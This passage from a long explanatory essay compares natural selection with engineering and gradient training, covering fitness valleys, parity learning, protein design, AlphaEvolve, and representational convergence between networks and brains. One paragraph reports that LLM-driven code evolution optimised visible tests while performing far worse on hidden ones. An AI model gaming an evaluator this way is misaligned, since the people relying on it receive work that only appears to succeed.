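- 0.001 for a neutral mutation, since each of the 1,000 individuals is equally likely to become the ancestor of everyone
- about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for a mutation that lowers fitness by 1 per cent.

If the harmful mutation occurs once in a million births, a population of 1,000 produces a new carrier about once every 1,000 generations. The mutation would take about 24 trillion generations on average to spread to everyone. Luck matters more in small populations. In a population of 100, the same mutation has a chance of about 0.003 of spreading to everyone, roughly a third of the chance for a mutation that neither helps nor harms.

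### Crossing before the first mutation is lost

A population can cross a valley much sooner if B arises while A is still rare. Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, calculated how often this happens. With the numbers above, the argument goes like this:

1. An individual is born with mutation A. Its descendants are 1 per cent less fit than the rest, so its line eventually dies out, but on average it includes 100 individuals before it does.
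2. Each of them has a one-in-a-million chance of also gaining mutation B.
3. An individual with both mutations is 1 per cent fitter than the original type, so its line has a 2 per cent chance of taking over.

The chance that a new carrier of A leads to the population crossing the valley is therefore about 100 × 0.000001 × 0.02, or two in a million. That is nearly 50,000 times the chance that A spreads to everyone without B. Biologists call this kind of crossing stochastic tunnelling, because most of the population never has the harmful intermediate genotype.

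Crossing would still take a population of 1,000 about 500 million generations. A population of a million would need about 500,000 generations, because it produces new carriers a thousand times as often. Bacteria that divide every hour would go through that many generations in about 57 years, but an animal that breeds once a year would take about half a million years.

If A is harmless, crossing is far easier. Most new lines still die out within a few generations, but about one in T lasts for T generations and grows to about T members, giving B roughly T² chances to appear. Most of B's chances therefore come from rare, long-lived lines. In this example, a harmless A would make success about 100 times as likely as an A that lowers fitness by 1 per cent, provided the population is large. Weissman and colleagues also found that needing three mutations instead of two reduces the chance of success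 surprisingly little if the intermediates are harmless. With these mutation rates and advantages, success becomes about 10 times less likely, not a million times, though the population has to be much larger than 100,000.

A population is also less likely to cross a fitness valley when another improvement is available immediately. Ochs and Desai found that populations of intermediate size are most likely to take the immediate improvement, even if it leads to a dead end. Small populations can drift across a valley, while large ones produce enough double mutants to tunnel through it.

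Sex can bring A and B together from different parents, but it can also separate them again. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher, in *The rate of fitness-valley crossing in sexual populations*, found that a little genetic mixing can speed up crossing by up to several orders of magnitude, while a lot of mixing slows it down. In large populations with plenty of mixing, crossing becomes practically impossible if each mutation alone substantially reduces fitness.

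In *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?*, Nelson and Grishin (2019) simulated valley crossing in whole genes for very small proteins. They estimated that over about six million years, such a gene has roughly a 10 per cent chance of crossing a valley so deep that its harmful intermediate would almost never spread to the whole population. In the deepest crossings, though, a second mutation mostly undid the damage by restoring a similar amino acid at the same position, so these populations ended up close to where they started.

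### Ways round a valley

A genotype is a fitness peak only if all its neighbours are less fit, and a genotype with thousands of genes has thousands of neighbours. A picture of hills and valleys hides this because it has only two horizontal directions. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) shows how a temporary change in a third gene can help a population reach a fitter genotype. The direct routes from abc to ABc are blocked, but a population can gain C, then A and B, and finally lose C again, with fitness rising at every step.

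Larger experiments have found landscapes that have many peaks but are still easy to climb. Srivastava and colleagues describe one for the enzyme DHFR in which uphill routes lead to all the high peaks from almost the same large set of genotypes. Even when researchers assign fitness to genotypes at random, an average peak can have an uphill route from about 53 per cent of genotypes, if the gene is long and each position has four possible letters.

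A population may not take an uphill route even if one exists. In another set of models, allowing more letters at each position created more uphill routes to the highest peak, but those routes made up a smaller share of all uphill routes. The measured landscapes also cover only a few genes or parts of genes, so biologists don't know how typical they are. None of this shows that there is an uphill route from legs to wheels.

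Extra dimensions help neural networks in the same way. A network is stuck at a low point only if its error rises in every direction, which is less likely with billions of parameters than with two.

### Climbs that take too long

Even without valleys to cross, a population can take impractically long to reach a peak. Kaznatcheev proved that on some landscapes with a single peak and a short uphill route to it from everywhere, a population that takes uphill steps at random usually needs an enormous number of them to reach the peak. That number grows faster than any fixed power of the number of genes.

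In a 2019 paper that Srivastava and colleagues discuss, Kaznatcheev gives an example with only 120 genes, in which the population always takes the best available step. Even if a new mutation took over the population every second, reaching the fitness peak would take longer than the time since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds. Srivastava and colleagues caution that nobody knows whether natural landscapes are like this, and that the model greatly simplifies evolution. Using a different model, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues similarly concluded in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014) that on many landscapes, the time needed to find a new function grows exponentially with gene length, even where selection provides a broad slope towards it.

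Kaznatcheev's 2013 paper has a more general result, which depends on a standard but unproved assumption in computer science. If the assumption is true, then for any evolutionary process there are fairly simple fitness landscapes on which it can't quickly reach even a local peak. In these landscapes, each gene's contribution to fitness depends on two other genes. The result holds even if populations reproduce sexually or have several mutations at once. Because the assumption is about fast computation in general, the same limit would apply to engineers with computers and to gradient descent. The result therefore gives engineers no general advantage over natural selection, although they may do better on the particular problems they face.

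The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* reports Kaznatcheev's view that slow climbing makes open-ended evolution possible. A population that never reaches a peak can keep improving indefinitely, even if its surroundings stay the same.

### What engineers can do that selection cannot

Engineers have other ways to reach a distant design. They can test a part by itself, as the Wright brothers did in 1901 when they put small model wings in a wind tunnel. They can keep going after complete failures, as SpaceX did when its first three Falcon 1 rockets failed to reach orbit and the fourth succeeded. They can copy a part from an unrelated machine, whereas a bat can't get feathers from a bird. They can also plan, and so build something that is useless until it's finished. The builders of the Channel Tunnel dug from both ends because they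 expected the halves to meet.

Gradient training has some of these advantages, mostly because engineers are running it.

| Engineers' advantage | Natural selection | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|
| Testing parts separately | Acts on whole organisms | Measures the whole network's error, but calculates a slope for each parameter |
| Continuing after failure | Only if some carriers still reproduce | Yes, because a bad network can go on training or return to a saved version |
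| Copying from other designs | Common in bacteria, rare in animals | Yes, through human writing or parts of other trained networks |
| Accepting a worse step as part of a plan | No | No, because each step follows the present slope |

Developers can make up for the last limitation by changing the network's structure, data or objective and restarting training. But gradient descent still moves in small steps, and on some tasks it misses solutions that researchers can build by hand.

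### Networks that exist but training does not find

Training can fail because no network of a given kind can do the task, or because such a network exists but training doesn't find it. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) makes this distinction when discussing parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The string 1011 has three 1s, so the answer is yes.

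Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, settled the first question for one small transformer. They set its parameters by hand so that it solved parity perfectly, but transformers they trained with the same numbers of layers and attention heads did not learn the task. One reason is that the hand-built solution is extremely sensitive to a parameter that helps calculate the fraction of 1s in the string. The network works perfectly when this parameter is exactly 1, but its error rises and falls rapidly as the parameter moves away from 1, so there is no steady slope leading back to the solution.

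Parity gives a search little to follow, as a harder version of the problem shows. Suppose that only positions 2, 5 and 9 of a 16-digit string count, and the network must discover this from examples. A network that has worked out positions 2 and 5 still gets only half the answers right, because a 1 at position 9 reverses the answer and is there half the time. It therefore scores no better than a network that has found none of the positions. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) explains that when many positions count, the gradient contains so little information about which ones they are that even slight errors in calculating it hide the answer. Random mutation and selection would have the same difficulty, as in the version of Dawkins's program that rewarded only the complete phrase.

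Breaking the problem into steps provides the missing slope, because it in effect lets training test the parts separately. If the answer depends on eight positions, a model can work out the parity of four pairs, combine the four results into two, and combine those into the answer. That makes seven problems, each involving only two values, and the paper proves that a transformer can learn them efficiently in sequence.

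Training can find a solution that works only on inputs like those used in training, even when the same kind of model could implement a general one. Chiang and Cholak built a transformer by hand that could decide whether a string of any length starts with a 1. Transformers trained on strings of up to 300 symbols learned to do this at those lengths but made mistakes on strings of 1,000.

A proof that training fails on a task doesn't always show that the task is inherently hard to learn. *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (2025) reports a proof that training fails to teach transformers to decide which of two values is more common in their input. This is surprising because each input value gives some evidence about the answer, and gradient descent can easily teach a simple linear model the same task. The failure probably depends on the kind of transformer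 and training in the proof.

A trained system can get round the limits of its training on parity by writing a program. An LLM can write the one line of code needed to count the 1s and check whether the total is odd.

### Proteins that nature did not make

Proteins allow a more direct comparison between evolution and engineering, because both work with the same material. A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually drawn from 20 common kinds, that folds into a shape that determines what it can do. In 2003 Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues made Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold nobody had seen in nature. About 10¹²¹ chains of that length are possible. The researchers chose the shape first and then used a computer to find a chain that should fold into it, so they didn't need a series of working ancestors leading to Top7.

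Top7 shows that engineers can reach a stable design that evolution either missed or did not keep. A fitness valley was not necessarily in the way, because Top7 had no function and selection may simply not have favored it.

Enzymes are harder to design because they have to speed up a chemical reaction as well as fold. *Protein engineering* (Smith and Chica, 2026) describes how early designers calculated where a few amino acids should sit to stabilise the reaction at its highest-energy point, then looked for a natural protein that could hold them there. The resulting enzymes worked only weakly because the calculations covered too few of the shapes a protein can take, ranked the designs inaccurately, and oversimplified the chemistry. Engineers can skip the intermediate steps only if their predictions are good enough.

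Designers usually made up for an enzyme's weak activity with directed evolution. They mutated the enzyme, tested many variants, kept the best and repeated. Planning gave them a new starting point, and artificial selection helped them improve on it. *Computational enzyme design by catalytic motif scaffolding*, published in December 2025, describes this approach as robust but unsuited to quickly creating efficient enzymes for reactions not found in nature. It aims instead to produce an efficient enzyme from the design alone.

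Biochemists usually measure an enzyme's efficiency by how fast it works when its starting material is scarce, in units of M⁻¹s⁻¹ (per molar per second). A typical natural enzyme has an efficiency of about 100,000 and can carry out roughly ten reactions a second when material is plentiful. The best natural enzymes have efficiencies above 100 million.

By 2025, the best designs were close to typical natural enzymes. *Harnessing Conformational Dynamics and Computational Design to Generate Novel Enzymes* (Kamerlin, 2025) reports an enzyme for the Kemp elimination, a standard test reaction, with an efficiency of about 5,000. Researchers then tested a few variants chosen with the help of a computer and raised the efficiency to about 20,000, with about 100 reactions a second. Also in 2025, Dina Listov, Sarel Fleishman and colleagues reported in *Nature* a computer-designed enzyme for the same reaction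 with an efficiency above 100,000.

These successes are not yet typical. *Bridging Algorithms and Biocatalysis*, a July 2026 review, reports that newly designed enzymes still tend to be less efficient than natural ones. Design works best for reactions and enzymes that chemists already understand in detail, and the Kemp elimination is one of the most thoroughly studied. The review also describes newer AI methods that generate a whole protein around the parts needed for a reaction, so designers no longer have to start from a natural protein. Engineers can therefore make proteins that evolution has not produced, but natural enzymes still work better for most of the reactions that living things need.

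### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, introduced in May 2025, combines an engineer's kind of proposal with selection. Google DeepMind built it to improve computer programs. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores the results. The system then repeats a loop:

1. It picks some of the better programs found so far and gives them to an LLM.
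2. The LLM suggests changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
4. The best working programs join the collection, from which the system picks again.

Gemini Flash, a fast model, supplies many ideas, while the more powerful Gemini Pro supplies fewer but better ones (Google DeepMind, 2025). In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) compare the LLM to a source of mutations and the evaluator to a fitness function.

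The selection half also has ways to avoid getting stuck, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two. One divides the programs into "islands" that evolve mostly separately, so that one early success doesn't take over everywhere. The other, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. These methods let a promising but unusual program survive while it is still worse than the leader, which would be much harder in a single population with strict competition.

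AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice reduces the 4 × 4 case to 49. According to DAIR.AI's summary of *AlphaEvolve*, the system found a method for tables of complex numbers that needs 48.

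Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule tasks, which recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made an important part of Gemini's code 23 per cent faster, which cut the model's training time by 1 per cent. That part must have accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time.

### What the language model and selection each contribute

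Mutating a random character usually breaks a program, while an LLM can rewrite twenty lines so that they still work together. It can also use ideas from other people's code. In a geometry problem described in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), an LLM replaced a single 14-sided arrangement with two seven-sided ones, one inside the other. Getting from the first arrangement to the second by moving one point at a time might well have meant passing through many worse ones.

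Pelleriti and colleagues studied 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, each with 100 rounds of changes. To test whether important improvements depended on luck, they took 36 of them and gave an LLM the same instructions and earlier programs ten more times. The LLM almost never reproduced the original program, but its new programs typically achieved about 76 per cent of the original score. Much of each improvement therefore came from the LLM's ability to improve a good starting program, which selection had helped to supply.

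Much of the evolutionary search also went into changes that mattered little. The most common change was adjusting numbers in the code, although changes to a program's basic structure were more likely to improve its score. About 30 per cent of the lines that the LLMs added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. Pelleriti and colleagues also took 15 programs from the middle of mathematics runs and tuned their numbers with a standard method, using only 24 tests each. Thirteen of them matched or beat the best program from the whole run, which means that the later rounds of evolution in those runs added little beyond what ordinary tuning could achieve.

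Changes that brought in outside software, such as an existing library of mathematical tools, were the most likely to help. Their odds of improvement were about 3.6 times as high as those of other changes. This figure is uncertain because there were only 104 such changes and human checkers often disagreed with the automatic labels for this category. But it fits the idea that copying from other designs is one of engineering's main advantages over animal evolution.

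An elaborate selection process may also be unnecessary. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that much simpler methods did about as well as specialised evolutionary systems in several fields. According to the paper, some apparent gains from evolution come from other parts of the setup, such as expert knowledge in the instructions. Neither this study nor Pelleriti's shows that selection contributes nothing, since even a simple method needs a way to tell good programs from bad ones.

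Which designs a search reaches depends on the evaluator that scores them. A poor evaluator can lead the search to a design that scores well but that nobody wants. Pelleriti and colleagues used hidden tests to rescore programs from a programming contest. On one problem, the system OpenEvolve had gained 1,606 rating points, while another system, ShinkaEvolve, had lost 1,610 even though its score on the visible tests had risen.

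People still do much of the work of defining what a search should optimize. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months refining their goals and evaluators for AlphaEvolve, often discovering what they had left out only when they saw early results. Repeated refinement is practical for a mathematical construction that a computer can check in seconds, but it is much harder for a year of office work, where results may take months to appear and people may disagree about whether they are good.

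## Whether training and evolution arrive at the same solutions

An evaluator scores a program on what it does, regardless of how it does it. Training and natural selection are similar, so even if both produced a system that recognises faces or finds its way home, the two systems might work quite differently inside. How alike such systems are matters for Karpathy's claim that LLMs are a non-animal kind of intelligence.

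### Behaviour, representation and mechanism

Two systems can be alike in behaviour, in representation or in mechanism. Behaviour is what a system does in response to an input. Representation is how its internal activity encodes things, for example whether a cat and a dog produce more similar activity than a cat and a lorry. Mechanism is the series of steps that turns this activity into a response.

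Most people add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Claude also answers 95, but partly by estimating that the total is about 92. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites this as one of several examples of AI using a collection of rules of thumb where a person would use one general method.

Researchers can easily confuse what a network represents with how it produces its answers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that they may be able to read a feature from a network's activity even though the network doesn't use that feature to produce its answer. To find out whether it does, they have to change the feature and see whether the answer changes.

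Behaviour is enough to judge a system's capability on a particular task. Representations similar to people's are a reason to expect the system to group new things as people do. Similar mechanisms would be the best reason to expect it to keep behaving as people do in untested situations. An LLM could therefore behave very much like a person and still be a different kind of mind in its mechanisms.

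### Edge detectors and the Platonic hypothesis

The best-known similarity between trained networks and brains is in the early stages of vision. Many cells in the visual cortex respond most strongly to an edge at a particular angle in a particular part of the scene. Networks trained on photographs usually develop similar edge detectors in their first layer, although nobody programs them in. Evolution and training have different objectives, but they probably produced similar detectors because both worked with the same kind of images. Objects have outlines, so edges are a compact way to describe a scene whatever the description is for.

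*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that this happens much more widely, with networks trained on different data and with different objectives converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Here the shadows are pictures and texts, and the world outside the cave is the reality that produces them.

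Huh and colleagues mainly argue that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possibilities. They add that larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one. When they compared 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to each other.

They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they listed the ten others that the vision model treated as most similar, then did the same for its caption with the language model. They scored each pair of lists by the fraction of items in common, so three matches out of ten scored 0.3, and averaged the scores over all the pictures. Better language models matched vision models more closely.

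Later tests have narrowed this claim. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the score depends heavily on the number of pictures. For one pair of models, it was 0.135 with 1,024 pictures and 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so both models match the photograph to it. In a huge collection, the vision model can match the photograph to a car in the same pose, while the language model matches it to a caption about the same model of car, so the two results differ even though both are sensible.

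A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times what chance would give with 15 million pictures. The two models' lists also continued to agree when they grew in proportion to the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

Some of the apparent convergence was a side effect of model size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that on some measures, networks with wider layers look more alike even if their representations are unrelated. Networks with more layers do too, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, the convergence in overall structure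 largely disappeared. The models still tended to place the same items near each other, but not at the same distances.

Koepke and colleagues had also found that newer language models no longer matched vision models more closely as they improved. In November 2026, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that they still did if the captions were accurate and informative. The correlation between a language model's score on a general knowledge test and its similarity to a vision model was 0.66 with these careful captions, but only 0.46 with the Wikipedia ones. It was still 0.59 after they cut the careful captions to a tenth of their length, so extra detail wasn't the main reason for the difference. Skill at mathematics had no significant correlation with similarity to vision models.

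Herbst and colleagues also found that vision and language models scored a little above 0.3 on the best captions, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same type. But they used only 1,024 pictures at a time, so their results don't refute the objection that fine details differ.

The evidence is stronger for models that all work with text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a method that translates one model's internal encoding of a document into another's without any examples of the same document encoded by both models. This would be very hard if each model arranged meanings in its own way.

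Inferring shared ideas from similar patterns also faces a philosophical objection. Suppose a pattern of brain activity occurs whenever a person sees a horse, and also when they mistake a cow for a horse at night. We can't tell from the correlation alone whether the pattern means "horse" or "horse, or cow at night". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the statistical measures used to support the Platonic hypothesis cannot solve it.

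All these studies compare networks with other networks, and all the networks learned from photographs and captions made by people. The models might agree because they are approaching reality or because they learned from the same human view of it.

### Comparing networks with brains

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, tested what makes a network resemble a brain. They trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision model that learns from pictures without labels. They measured how well each network's activity predicted people's brain activity when both were shown the same pictures.

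Training made the largest network more like a brain. The correlation between predicted and actual brain activity, averaged across the brain, rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after it. In the best-predicted spot it reached 0.45. Brain scans are noisy, so even a perfect model would score well below 1. Early in training, the network came to resemble areas that handle simple visual features, and much later it came to resemble areas at the front of the brain.

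Larger networks scored slightly higher, from 0.096 for one with 21 million parameters to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. Raugel and colleagues also trained identical networks on 10 million pictures each, showing either everyday human surroundings, cells under a microscope or the ground from satellites. The networks trained on everyday pictures were the most brain-like. So even with the same objective and learning method, a network becomes more like a human brain when its training pictures show what people see.

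Better performance doesn't always bring networks closer to brains. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that on three tests, vision networks stopped becoming more similar to primates, and in some cases became less similar, as they reached human or superhuman accuracy. It suggests that the networks may be using visual strategies that primates don't. This is compatible with Raugel's results if networks first learn what any good visual system needs and then find their own shortcuts.

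### Grid cells

When a rat explores an open box, some cells in its entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, fire when the rat is at regularly spaced points on the floor. Neuroscientists call them grid cells because the points form a grid of equilateral triangles. Many think the cells help with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements.

In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Nature* that similar cells had appeared in a trained network. The network had to work out an agent's location from its speed and changes of direction. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like patterns. Agents that used the network could also take shortcuts. Evolution and gradient descent seemed to have solved the same problem in the same way.

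Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged this in 2022 in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained thousands of networks with different designs on path integration. Most learned to track position, but few developed grid cells.

The outcome depended heavily on the training targets. Networks in these models are usually trained to predict the activity of simulated place cells, each of which fires in one part of the box, rather than to report coordinates. Grids appeared when researchers gave each place cell's activity a central peak surrounded by a ring of reduced activity. The width they chose for this pattern determined how far apart the grid points were.

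*Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) reproduced grid cells "under a proper setting of training parameters", but also found grid-like activity in networks whose tasks did not involve space. The review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) reports that another early network often produced square grids, whereas a rat's are triangular. It also reports that no trained network has reproduced the mechanism neuroscientists have proposed for path integration in the brain, which relies on cells that respond to both position and direction.

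A network may not need its grid cells for path integration. *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) cites a 2023 paper whose title reports that other cells, "but not grid cells", are responsible for path integration in virtual agents. If the same is true of Banino's network, it shares a representation with the rat but uses a different mechanism for path integration.

The resemblance between grid cells in trained networks and in brains need not be a coincidence. *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022) derives grid cells from a few general requirements, so they may be an efficient code for space that many systems would find under the right conditions. But researchers who train these networks already know about grid cells. If they adjust a network until it produces them, the result shows that training can arrive at evolution's solution, but is only weak evidence of how often it would do so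 without those adjustments.

### One skull from two networks

Kumar and colleagues found the opposite case, in which networks that behaved almost identically differed greatly inside. One set of the networks they compared came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures, each drawn by a small neural network, and chose the ones they liked. The program then made altered copies of the chosen networks, and the user chose again. Users could also continue from pictures that others had published. Over many generations, they turned abstract blobs into a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

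Each network calculates the colour of one point at a time from the point's position. The picture is therefore a complete record of the network's behaviour, and researchers can also draw the activity of every unit in the network as a picture.

Kumar and colleagues took the network that draws the skull, rearranged it into standard layers and replaced its parameters with random ones. They then trained it with gradient descent to draw the same skull. After 100,000 steps, the new picture looked identical to the old one.

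In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the units show irregular patterns, and the left and right halves match only in the final picture.

Kumar and colleagues compared the networks by gradually changing one weight at a time. In the evolved skull network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink, while the rest of the image still looked like a skull. In the evolved apple network, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. Changing a weight in the trained networks usually broke the symmetry or smeared several features at once.

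Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it encodes one idea in several separate places, and entangled, because unrelated features affect each other. They suspect that LLMs have the same fault and that it harms generalisation, creativity and continual learning. Part of their evidence is that GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but said that 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese made 10 animals. GPT-4 got both right, which they say could mean that it had learned a single method of adding, or only that it had seen more examples.

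This test is a very small basis for conclusions about LLMs, since it covers three pictures and each network had to learn only one. A network that had to draw thousands of different skulls would gain much more from representing symmetry once. The choice of pictures also favours the evolved networks, because a small, orderly network had already drawn each one. An orderly solution was therefore certain to exist, which may not be true of an ordinary photograph.

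The test also doesn't compare natural selection with training, because people chose the pictures, and people like symmetry. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study that used the same evolutionary method with a fixed target picture and nobody choosing. It produced much more bloated networks than the originals. They therefore think the important difference may be between exploring freely and aiming at a fixed target, and they don't blame gradient descent itself.

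Follow-up work supports this. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the first network's internal activity, and rewarded the first network when its activity was easy to compress. With this reward, gradient descent produced a network that drew the butterfly using much more regular internal units.

The method also helped with division modulo 97, where only the remainder after dividing by 97 matters. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. A small transformer memorised its practice problems in under 1,000 steps, but took about 79,000 to solve new ones. In a typical comparison, adding the objective without changing the search cut the number of steps needed by a factor of about 12.

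Ordinary training can also produce tidy representations. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes how a transformer can represent independent parts of its world separately, in directions at right angles to one another.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

LLMs learn from human text, so it is hard to tell whether human ideas appear in them because those ideas fit the world or because people wrote them down. AlphaZero is a useful comparison because it learned chess without human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still predict many human chess concepts from its internal activity. The rules of chess must have been enough to lead it to these concepts.

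AlphaZero also seems to have ideas that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for them in four steps:

1. They compared the moves AlphaZero planned to make with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a pattern of internal activity that separated the two.
2. They found other positions in which the same pattern separated good plans from bad ones.
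3. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of these positions and kept the pattern only if that version then did better on the others.
4. They discarded patterns that activity from human games could account for as well as activity from AlphaZero's own.

They then tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, could learn the remaining ideas. Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

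| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. Results improved on 8 of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which in one continuation let White give up the queen and still have the better position. Players have long known how to provoke weaknesses like this, but they don't usually do it to prepare a sacrifice this large and slow.

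The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from easier puzzles in the second round. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions could also have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general. But the scores may understate what the players learned. In an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues noted that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

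The results suggest that people can learn at least some ideas that a machine found without their help. They don't show how many of AlphaZero's ideas people can't learn, because Schut and colleagues discarded any idea that they couldn't teach to a weaker version of AlphaZero.

### How human text affects what models learn

An LLM's training pulls it towards human ideas much more strongly than AlphaZero's did. To predict what people write, a network has to use their categories, follow their arguments and reproduce their mistakes. Karpathy stresses how different the pressures on animals and LLMs are, but accepts that this makes the difference "muddled".

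How "non-animal" an LLM is therefore depends on what one compares. It has no body or inborn drives, and it may add numbers in a way no person would, but its concepts are probably much closer to ours. It also resembles humans more than other animals, because its training text contains what people thought worth writing down and almost nothing of what other animals know.

Models' solutions could become less human as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. A reward for correct proofs doesn't favour a human style of proof, though pretraining leads the model to start with human styles. With enough training it might move away from them, as AlphaZero's play moved away from human principles. We should expect the most human ideas where a model has learned mainly from people's writing, and the least familiar ones where it has trained for a long time against a reliable checker, as in mathematics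 and programming.
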